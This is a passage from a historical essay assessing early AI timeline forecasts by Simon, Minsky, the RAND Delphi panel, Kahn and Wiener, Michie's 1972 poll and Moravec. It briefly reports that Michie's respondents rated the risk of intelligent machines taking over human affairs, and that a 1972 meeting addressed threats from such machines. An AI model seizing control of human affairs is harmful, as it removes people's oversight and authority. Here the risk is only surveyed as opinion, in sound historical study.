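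## Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, the forecasts most often quoted

Most of the early AI forecasts that people still quote come from two founders of the field. Herbert Simon was an economist and psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where he and Allen Newell worked on some of the first AI programs. Marvin Minsky worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The usual quotations come from a 1957 talk, a 1960 essay, a 1967 textbook and a 1970 article in Life magazine. Minsky also made a relevant remark in 1961.

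| Statement | Event | Wording of the date | Year it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer takes the chess title, proves an important theorem and writes admired music; psychology turns to programs | "within ten years" | 1967 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines handle the whole range of problems that people do | "in a visible future" | None |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can | "within twenty years" | 1980 |
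| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | None |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | None |
| Attributed to Minsky, 1970 | A machine has average human intelligence | "from three to eight years" | 1973 to 1978 |

None of these statements mentions 2000, and the latest year their wording implies is 1980. Some give no date, and a reader would have to assume one to treat them as forecasts for the end of the century. The statements are good evidence that leading researchers were too optimistic, but they give little reason to think anyone expected human-level AI in 2000.

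### Four forecasts for 1967

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of an address that Simon gave at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. Operations research applies mathematics to management. Simon argued that it had succeeded mainly with well-structured problems, which have numerical goals and a known method of solution, and that most of an executive's decisions are not of this kind. He expected computers to handle these other decisions with heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. His best example was the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw to search for proofs of theorems in logic. He admitted that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

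Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the forecasts that followed. Within ten years, a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. It would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, gives the full wording of this last forecast, which also allows for "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

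Simon then said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that the range of problems they could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This was the closest he came in the talk to predicting human-level AI. He gave the ten-year limit for a different claim, so it is wrong to report that he promised human-level AI by 1967.

The chess forecast is the easiest to score. The strongest programs of 1968 played well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an online archive of failed forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline, in a match that was not for the title. Crocker (1997), in *Re*, a mailing-list post, argued that the forecast had still not come true, because IBM had tuned the machine to beat Kasparov and it would probably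 not have survived the preliminary rounds of a championship. No machine in 1967 was good enough to need barring from a championship, though a literal reader could say that Simon's proviso about the rules excuses the forecast, since championships do not admit computers.

Some people could see this coming. In a recollection on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, someone who had read about Newell, Simon and Shaw's chess program remembers laughing at the forecast, having known too much about chess to believe it. (The same person remembers the talk as having taken place in 1956.)

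The usual candidates for the important theorem were also proved after 1967. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer in 1976, but they designed the proof and the machine checked the cases. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The Robbins proof is closer to what Simon described, but people had already stated the conjecture, so a strict reader could still object that the program did not "discover" the theorem.

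The music forecast may have needed very little progress to come true. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and someone Simon considered a competent judge had told him the results were aesthetically interesting. But Simon did not say which critics had to approve, or how many, so there is no agreed way to decide whether the forecast came true.

Psychologists took up Simon's approach more slowly than he expected. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found from the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, that it was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, including 56 hours of debugging and maintenance. The approach spread in the late 1970s, when psychologists got their own computers. Simon had correctly forecast the direction psychology was taking,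 though the change came later than 1967.

Two later assessments disagree about all four forecasts. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts one success, chess. Langlois (2002) reports in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon in 1994 counted every prediction as a success except chess, which was off by only a factor of four. Multiplying the original ten-year deadline by four moves the chess forecast to 1997, the year Deep Blue won. Simon and the blogger disagree partly because neither holds the forecasts to that original deadline, which chess, theorems and psychology all missed.

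Simon never accepted that his forecasts had gone badly. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "highly successful" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons. He joked that some people never seem to learn. Good changed his dates before they expired. Simon comes close to the believer in rwallace's complaint, who does not treat a miss as evidence, though Simon did not set a new date and then miss that one too.

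Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, immediately criticized the talk. He thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what the words meant. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to humans. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman also sarcastically advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions."

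### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his most quoted forecast in an essay called *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* It appeared in *Management and corporations, 1985*, which Anshen and Bach (1960) edited for the tenth anniversary of Simon's business school. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which meant by 1980.

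Many later writers take the sentence from Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and so arrive at 1985. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, for example, gives 1965 as the year of the prediction and 1985 as the predicted arrival. The title of the 1960 volume makes the mistake easier to miss, because its contributors were writing about 1985. The forecast failed by either date, but a reader who finds both 1980 and 1985 could easily conclude that Simon had postponed it by five years, when he had only reprinted it.

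Muehlhauser, who read the passage in context, doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. Simon's example was a computer that is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. If a firm moves one such computer from the accounts to dictation, it replaces a hundred stenographers but has to hire a thousand bookkeepers, so it does better to leave dictation to people.

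Muehlhauser's reading is reasonable. Simon expected people to keep the jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving that nobody has reduced to a routine. He also wrote that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than the brain. If he thought machines would still be bad at these jobs in 1980, he can't have meant "any work" literally.

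The case for taking him literally is stronger. As the bookkeeping example shows, people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do far better, so Simon could expect people to keep certain jobs and still think machines could do them. He began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one, about the jobs people would keep, with "Economically". Elsewhere in the essay he expected that we would have the technical means to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than twenty-five years. He also wrote that it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities within a decade, by 1970.

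Simon did forecast something close to human-level AI by 1980, and he was wrong. A different machine for each job would satisfy his sentence, but his remark about duplicating the brain suggests that he had general ability in mind. Quoting the sentence alone is also unfair to him, because it makes him sound as if he expected machines to take everyone's job, when he was arguing the opposite. Langlois wrote in 2002 that the essay's forecasts about work had held up remarkably well, with people moving out of routine tasks and into maintenance, design, management and personal service.

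### Minsky's "generation"

Minsky was more careful about dates in his own publications. Muehlhauser quotes a 1961 statement in which Minsky was very optimistic about the eventual outcome and said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". Minsky was 33 then and died in 2016, so even if "our lifetime" meant only his own, the forecast covered 55 years. He also said only that machines "may" surpass us, so it is hard to show that he was wrong.

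Minsky was bolder in his 1967 textbook, where he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. He did not say how long a generation is. Twenty years gives 1987, 25 gives 1992, and 33, from the old rule of three generations to a century, gives 2000. Any single year listed beside this quotation is therefore the compiler's choice, and a compiler who wants an example of AI predicted for 2000 can get one by choosing 33 years.

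What Minsky predicted is nearly as open to interpretation as the date. "Few compartments" allows for some exceptions, and "substantially" for some unfinished work. But in 2000 computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation or understand a children's story, so the forecast failed even if we use the longest of these generations. This forecast counts against Minsky more than the 1961 remark does, because he said he was convinced.

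### The quotation in Life magazine

The most extreme forecast is one that Darrach (1970) attributed to Minsky in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him, "with quiet certitude", that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The machine would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. If Minsky said this, he forecast an intelligence explosion by about 1979, which is bolder than anything Good published after 1962.

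Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser has collected the evidence, which includes two histories of AI. Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and denied the quotations, and Daniel Crevier reports that he denied them vehemently when he saw the article in print. His denial is more credible because the forecast could still have come true in 1970, so he was not trying to escape a failed prediction. He repeated the denial in an interview published in 1997, calling the quotation "made up".

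Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of Shakey, thought the whole article was unreliable. McCorduck quotes him as saying that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

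The robot's known history fits this account. *1967*, an online history of Shakey, has photographs from October 1969 of the robot finding a ramp, pushing it against a platform and rolling up to push off a block, the feat Darrach claimed to have watched. The team finished the first version of Shakey late in 1969 and the second by the end of 1971, so a visit in 1970 would have fallen between them. Darrach may have described a real demonstration from the year before as if he had been there.

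The article also contains plain errors. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing" and misspells the robot's name throughout. He claims that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but Crevier commented that it could barely negotiate straight corridors. These errors make Darrach's notes harder to trust, though they don't prove that he invented a quotation. Raphael's testimony is also limited, because he worked in California and Minsky in Massachusetts. He could judge how Darrach had described Shakey but not what Minsky had said.

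On the other hand, Minsky was an optimist, as his statements of 1961 and 1967 show. Moravec later wrote that when John McCarthy, another founder of the field, set up an AI project at Stanford in 1963, he was aiming for full machine intelligence within ten years, and that this seemed plausible then. But if Darrach quoted him accurately, Minsky shortened his forecast from a generation in 1967 to at most eight years in 1970, and Darrach reports nothing that would explain the change.

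Darrach also wrote that he had checked the forecast with other AI researchers. Many called it somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but all agreed that such a machine would come. This support is limited because it comes from the same reporter in the same article. Still, someone inventing a sensational forecast would have had little reason to add that other experts found it too optimistic. Perhaps Minsky said something about three to eight years, and Darrach left out a condition or applied the timeframe to the wrong achievement.

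Minsky's own account of what he believed at the time is also hard to confirm. In the 1997 interview he said he had believed in "realism", as expressed in McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky citing this remark is from 1981. McCarthy was saying "five to 500 years" by 1977, when he explained that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he put as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. These records don't show what either man thought in 1970.

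Minsky's rebuttal might settle some of this, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy and asked whether anyone still had one. Without it, nobody can tell whether Minsky denied the whole passage or only the dates. The quotation is too doubtful to count as his forecast, and a careful compiler would mark it as attributed to him and denied when it was published. AGIRecord's *Marvin Minsky* lists it as his prediction, due in 1978, and says it failed because AI research stalled in the 1970s.

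Even people who check the originals can misquote them. Darrach's article has the machine "begin to educate itself", but Muehlhauser's transcription has it "be able to educate itself". This small change turns what the machine will do into what it could do.

### Contemporaries who doubted it

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched AI as a field. In a 1961 panel discussion, he agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain. But somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do, and the imitation might be very slow. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) gives an example of the difficulty from the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who pointed out that people often don't know how they recognise a pattern. A programmer of the time therefore had to specify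 a method that people used but could not explain.

Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, in which groups of components share the work and no single component has an easily described job. That resembles the artificial neural networks behind today's AI. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent. In a 1963 article, he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming in the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells unless brain research made a breakthrough. He thought the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Muehlhauser points out that Shannon was probably better known at the time than either Simon or Minsky, so an outsider had good reason to listen to him.

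John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, took part in the same discussion in 1961. He said he was no expert on computers and listed some things they did badly. McCarthy told him his general picture was almost completely false because it assumed computers would stay as they were. Pierce said he was "not at all converted". Minsky then said that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, might possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, although he doubted it. He also offered to bet that a 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a human. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky's bets had no deadline, so Pierce could never have won them.

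In 1960, the year of Simon's essay, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported a more modest forecast. A group studying the Air Force's future research had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. Simon expected machines to be capable of all human work by the same year. A list that recorded only dates would put both forecasts under 1980.

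The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser read the report and concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though McCorduck's history had given him the impression that Dreyfus was badly misinformed. He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to the report, and had often misrepresented it when they did.

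Dreyfus made himself easy to misrepresent by often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. His claim has held up well for those methods. Taken literally, though, it is a prediction that no digital computer will ever do these things, and language models running on digital hardware have since done much of what the optimists of the 1960s hoped for.

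The story people tell against Dreyfus is that he lost a chess game to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, soon after making much of the fact that a ten-year-old had beaten Newell and Simon's program. Simon enjoyed recalling the loss in an interview with Stewart (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*. The defeat was embarrassing for Dreyfus, but the forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967 was still wrong.

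## What experts said when they were asked, 1964 to 1973

Good, Simon and Minsky chose to publish their forecasts. Two studies from the same period collected forecasts by asking people for them, including people who expected nothing soon. In the first, RAND, a research organisation, asked about a machine that could pass an IQ test. The second was a poll of computer scientists about human-level AI itself.

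### The RAND study and the Delphi method

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) aimed to map out the next fifty years. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Gordon and Helmer divided the experts into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

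They used the Delphi method, which RAND dates to its own work in the late 1940s. Experts who meet in person may follow a persuasive speaker, side with the majority, or defend an opinion because they have stated it publicly. Delphi separates the experts and replaces their discussion with a series of questionnaires. This study had four, about two months apart.

1. In the first round, the experts suggest developments that they think could happen within the period.
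2. The organisers combine the suggestions into a list. For each item, every expert spreads 100 points of probability over a series of time periods, and the organisers work out the year by which that expert gives the item an even chance.
3. The organisers tell the panel where it roughly agrees and invite objections. They send the disputed items back, sometimes reworded, and ask people with unusually early or late dates for their reasons.
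4. In the last round, the experts see the majority's view next to the minority's reasons and give their dates again.

Gordon and Helmer reported the median date for each item and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the second-round median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. A quarter of the panel thought there was an even chance of having such forecasts by 1972, half by 1975, and a quarter only after 1988.

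### A machine with an IQ above 150

The automation panel considered machine intelligence in three of its four rounds, and the question changed each time.

| Round | Event | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Computing machines become the most significant intelligence on earth | Apparently 2030 | Upper quartile "never" |
| Third | A machine comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1995 | 1985 and 2025 |
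| Fourth | The same, where "comprehends" means responding to questions in printed English, perhaps with diagrams | 1990 | 1984 and 2000 |

(The first median is hard to read in the US government's copy.)

Gordon and Helmer thought the original item was ambiguous, so they reworded it. The new version was clearer but described a much smaller achievement. An IQ test is a set of short puzzles with known answers, and a machine could do well on it without being able to run an office or learn a trade. After the rewording, the median predicted date moved about 35 years earlier. If someone compiling forecasts labelled both versions "AI", the panel would appear to have become far more optimistic within a few months.

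The science panel considered almost the same statement as the original, that computing machines would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth. Its consensus was that this would not happen within fifty years, if ever, and it reached the same conclusion about the use of telepathy in communications. The study that produced the date of 1990 therefore also contained a prediction that this would not happen before about 2013.

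In the final round, about three quarters of the answers gave the IQ machine even odds by 2000, though at least a quarter still put the date at 2000 or later. No machine could do this in 1990 or 2000, so the panel was too optimistic. The automation panel was also very small. It returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth, so three quarters of the final round was about fourteen people at most.

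The panel's membership also changed between rounds. The participation figures are consistent with a total of 26 panellists. Only four answered all four questionnaires, and eleven answered just one. Some of the movement in the median may therefore have come from newcomers rather than from panellists changing their minds.

The gap between the quartiles shrank from 40 years in the third round to 16 in the fourth. One argument the panel saw between those rounds was that the machine would arrive within twenty years because researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. That may have persuaded some people to choose an earlier date. But the definition of "comprehends" was also new, and Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that Delphi still puts mild, anonymous social pressure on people who disagree with the group. Closer agreement after feedback is not evidence that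 the agreed date is more accurate.

The final dates also sound more confident than the panellists were. A median of 1990 means that a typical panellist thought the machine as likely to arrive after 1990 as before it. Gordon and Helmer also asked panellists for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for even odds. Applied to 1990, which was 26 years ahead, that ratio gives 1964 + 1.8 × 26, or about 2011. The ratio is an average over many items, not the panel's own answer about the IQ machine, but it suggests that most panellists were far from sure of seeing one by 2000.

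The study's summary left out most of these details. In a sketch of the world in 2000, Gordon and Helmer wrote that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Anyone who quoted only that phrase could easily present it as an expert forecast of human-level AI by 2000.

Few of the respondents are likely to have worked on AI. Gordon and Helmer's breakdown by profession lists 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and five writers, among others, but has no category for computer scientists. Respondents who agreed to be named include Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and the mathematician Richard Hamming. Some people volunteered answers for panels other than their own, which Gordon and Helmer thought had diluted the expertise. They also conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and did not claim that the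 predictions were reliable.

RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts many of the study's predictions as successes, including artificial organs and oral contraceptives. Those successes are weak evidence of how well the panel judged machines, because different panellists answered about different technologies.

### Kahn and Wiener's year 2000

Three years after the RAND study, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, the book whose forecasts of a hundred "very likely" innovations turned out to be overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, counts it among the most famous and respected works of its kind. Kahn and Wiener volunteered their forecasts rather than being asked for them, but the book's title makes it an obvious place to look for the claim that AI was due in 2000.

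Kahn and Wiener thought that by 2000 computers would probably match or surpass some of people's most human-like intellectual abilities, perhaps including some aesthetic and creative ones. They left open whether computers had inherent limits. They were optimistic about computers, but in this passage they did not predict human-level AI by 2000, which would require nearly all of those abilities in one machine. Because their forecast covers only some abilities, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 could arguably satisfy it.

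### The poll that Michie reported

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, published the first known survey about human-level AI. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973), an article in *Nature*, describes his poll of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the subject until 2005.

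Michie showed the results only as a graph. The percentages people now cite come from a table that Oscar Firschein, Stephen Coles and colleagues published later in 1973. A compiler who listed Michie and Firschein as two surveys would count the same answers twice.

| Answer | Share | Years it implies, counted from 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
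| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The number of answers is slightly uncertain. Michie gives 67 people, but AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives 63 respondents. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive.) Four people probably skipped this question. Michie reports another result only for "those replying", which suggests that not everyone answered every question.

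The percentages add up to 101, and no split of 63 or 67 people would produce these three figures. The closest fit for 63 is 17, 20 and 26 people, but 26 would round to 41%. Perhaps Firschein's group rounded several narrower categories and somebody later added the rounded figures. The discrepancy is about one person, so it doesn't affect the conclusions.

The date is uncertain too. Michie wrote in February 1973 that the poll had taken place "last year", which is why people date it to 1972. But he based the article on lectures he gave in November 1972, and if he carried the phrase over from them, the poll took place in 1971. That would make each date in the table one year earlier.

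A bigger weakness is that little is known about the method. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. He did not explain how the organisers chose the 67, or how many others declined to answer. Muehlhauser adds that nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Michie himself wrote that there was no objective basis yet for predicting the rate of development, and that he could only record samples of subjective opinion.

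The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of respondents thought it negligible, most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

### How many could have expected it by 2000?

AI Impacts gives the poll's median as fifty years, which would put human-level AI in 2022. That is the third most distant in a comparison with ten surveys from 2005 onwards. But the respondents apparently had no options between 20 and 50 years, so the median is much less precise than it looks.

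If people read the options as limits, so that "50 years" meant more than 20 but no more than 50, the median answer falls between 1992 and 2022. If the expectations of those who chose "50 years" were spread evenly across that range, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014, but the poll gives no way to check whether they were.

In 1972, the year 2000 was 28 years away, which falls inside the same gap. Everyone in the first group (27%) expected human-level AI by 2000. The second group (32%) expected it between 1992 and 2022, and the third group did not expect it until after 2022. At most 27% + 32%, or 59%, could therefore have expected it by 2000, but only if everyone in the second group had a date in the first eight years of their range in mind, which is hard to believe. If their dates were spread evenly, 8/30 of them would have expected it by 2000, and the total would be 27% + (8/30 ×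 32%), or about 36%.

It could also be lower, because some people may have picked the option closest to their own estimate. Someone who expected human-level AI in 28 years, or 2000, would then have chosen 20 rather than 50, and so would someone who expected it in 33 years, or 2005. The 27% would then include everyone who expected it by 2000 and some who expected it later.

About two fifths of the respondents thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away, however they read the options, so the answers do not support the claim that experts in the early 1970s agreed on 2000. Expecting it by about then was still common, since at least a quarter of the field probably gave a date within a few years of 2000 or earlier.

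Grace (2015) wrote in *Michie and overoptimism* that these scientists do not seem especially optimistic, and that almost three quarters of their predictions had not yet proved wrong. That figure was correct in January 2015, when only the 20-year answers had expired. The 50-year answers expired in 2022 without human-level AI, which raised the share of wrong predictions to 59%. The largest group, who had answered "more than 50 years", were right.

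### The mood in 1972

The poll might look cautious only because it came after the field's early hopes had collapsed. The field had certainly suffered setbacks by 1972. According to Muehlhauser's survey of the histories, an advisory committee reported in 1966 that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for that research soon dried up too.

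The best-known setback for AI research in Britain came after the poll. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical survey of AI for the Science Research Council, and it led the British government to end its support for AI research at all but two universities. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) printed the survey with several replies, including one from Michie. Michie's *Nature* article had already cited the survey as forthcoming, so some people may have known what to expect, but the respondents could not have been reacting to its publication or to the cuts.

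Some of the field was still optimistic. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" when he visited as a new student in 1974. When he joined it a few years later, the problems looked much harder to him. Muehlhauser concludes that most AI researchers had begun to see how difficult human-level AI would be by the early to middle 1970s, which puts the poll near the start or in the middle of that change.

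Michie himself thought that complete systems "at the most primitive level" were not very far off, but he declined to say how long it would then take to reach near-human performance. He listed seven abilities that even a primitive intelligent system should have, such as making plans from an internal model of its surroundings, recovering from mistakes, and learning from past successes and failures. The computer that guided Apollo to the moon scored well on only one of them, because programmers had prepared it for every probable situation. A robot sent to the tobacconist's would need far more intelligence, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

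Others in the field had also become reluctant to name a date. In June 1972 Michie, John McCarthy and eight other men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. According to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), which draws on archival records, they met to address threats to humanity from machines with intelligence comparable to a person's. That spring McCarthy held that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made.

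McCarthy had given up the ten-year goal he set in 1963. That fits the idea that disappointment had already made people more cautious, but he is only one person. No poll of AI researchers is known from 1960 or 1965, when Simon and Minsky were most confident, so there is no way to tell whether the 42% who said "more than 50 years" had become less optimistic or had never been optimistic.

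## Books and essays of the microcomputer years

Unlike McCarthy, who was waiting for discoveries, Hans Moravec, one of his students at Stanford, blamed slow computers for much of the difficulty and tried to calculate when fast enough ones would go on sale. Most of the writers who named dates between 1975 and 1990 used some version of his method:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does.
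2. Extend the trend in the price or speed of computers.
3. Read off the year in which an affordable computer matches the brain.

Vernor Vinge also relied on hardware trends when he wrote about the singularity in 1993. This method gives a year for a powerful enough machine, but a forecast of human-level AI also requires an assumption about when somebody will write the programs.

### A million PDP-10s

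*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compares the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran about a million instructions a second. It starts with eyesight. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and the visual cortex is about a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. The eye handles ten images a second, so the visual system performs 10,000 of these operations on million-point images every second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, making it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this factor to 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

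For the whole brain, Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. That makes 40 trillion bits a second, compared with at most ten million for the PDP-10. The ratio is about four million, though he gave it as a million.

Moravec then estimated the price of hardware equal to a brain. A small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10 would cost about $1,000, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors went into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the five after that. This thousandfold drop would bring the price to $1 million in 1986.

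A general formula shows which of these guesses matter. If the price falls tenfold every T years, the wait is

T × log₁₀(price now / price someone will pay)

Because of the logarithm, errors in the estimate for the brain change the forecast little. Muehlhauser notes that the brain has 86 billion neurons, but doubling the estimate adds only a year and a half to the wait when T is five. The rate at which prices fall matters more. Without the extra fall that Moravec expected from the microprocessor boom, his answer would have been 1991.

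Moravec's 1976 essay gave a date for hardware. In a revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he added the condition, "Suppose further that software development keeps pace". Machines able to think as well as people would then begin to appear in ten years, and fifteen years after that they would cost about as much as a pocket calculator. The text is dated both July 1976 and 1978, so the first machines were due in 1986 or 1988 and the cheap ones in 2001 or 2003. This is a forecast of human-level AI before 2000, but only on Moravec's stated condition about software.

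### How Moravec's date moved

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), Moravec reached later dates than he had in 1976, though his estimate of the brain's computing power was unchanged. He started from the largest scientific computers, which cost $10 million and had about a hundred times the power of a PDP-10. Ten thousand of them would match a brain for $100 billion, which he considered too expensive. With prices falling tenfold every five years, the cost would drop to $10 million in twenty years, around 1998. Most of the delay came from his starting price, which was a hundred times higher than in 1976.

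The same essay contains Moravec's closest approach to an unconditional forecast for 2000. He wrote that within twenty years, better circuit design and falling prices "should allow human equivalent machines costing a year's salary". He was discussing hardware, so he probably meant machines with the computing power of a brain, though readers could fairly think he meant machines that think.

Elsewhere in the essay, Moravec expected "truly smart machines by 2010", based on a comparison with evolution rather than on prices. He reasoned that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, a similar time to get to simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to get to people. In his timeline, electronics produced switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines by 1980", so the next thirty-year step would end in 2010. The argument is weak because Moravec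 chose the milestones himself and the last one was still two years away when he wrote.

By the time of *Mind Children* (1988) he had redone the calculation. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to do the work of the retina, and multiplied by 10,000 to allow for the number of neurons in the rest of the brain. This gave ten trillion operations a second, the figure he used for the book's two hardware dates, 2010 and 2030. His forecast for AI itself was later. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's opening, where he expects robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. A description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's website says he expected human equivalence within forty years.

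| Written | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Hardware equal to a brain for $1 million | 1986 |
| 1978 revision | Machines that think as well as people, if software keeps pace | 1986 or 1988 |
| 1978 | Hardware equal to a brain for $10 million | About 1998 |
| 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | 2010 |
| 1988 | Hardware equal to a brain for $10 million | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | The same for $1,000 | 2030 |
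| 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | By 2038 |

AGIRecord scores *Mind Children* as a failed forecast, quoting a sentence in which Moravec is "confident" of computers with humanlike abilities "by around 2010". The quotation is unconfirmed. It does not appear in the passages from the book that reviewers and later critics reproduce, and in those passages 2010 refers to a supercomputer's power.

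Moravec is the best example so far of one person repeatedly moving his date back. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) he explained that the first date assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected one, and assumed spending like that of the weapons laboratories, which gave about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he waited for the power to reach ordinary computers. (He remembered the first plan as costing a few billion dollars, not the $1 million in the 1976 essay. He also dated his first write-up to 1974, so he may have had an earlier draft in mind.)

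These revisions differ from the pattern rwallace complained of. Moravec changed his first date years before it arrived, and the horizon grew from ten years to forty or fifty. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he expected another decade of progress, to about 2001, to make possible robots with the senses and movement of a reptile.

After 1988, Moravec stopped moving his predicted date later. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to 100 trillion operations a second, by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. But the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s.

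### Jastrow, Waltz, Solomonoff and Evans

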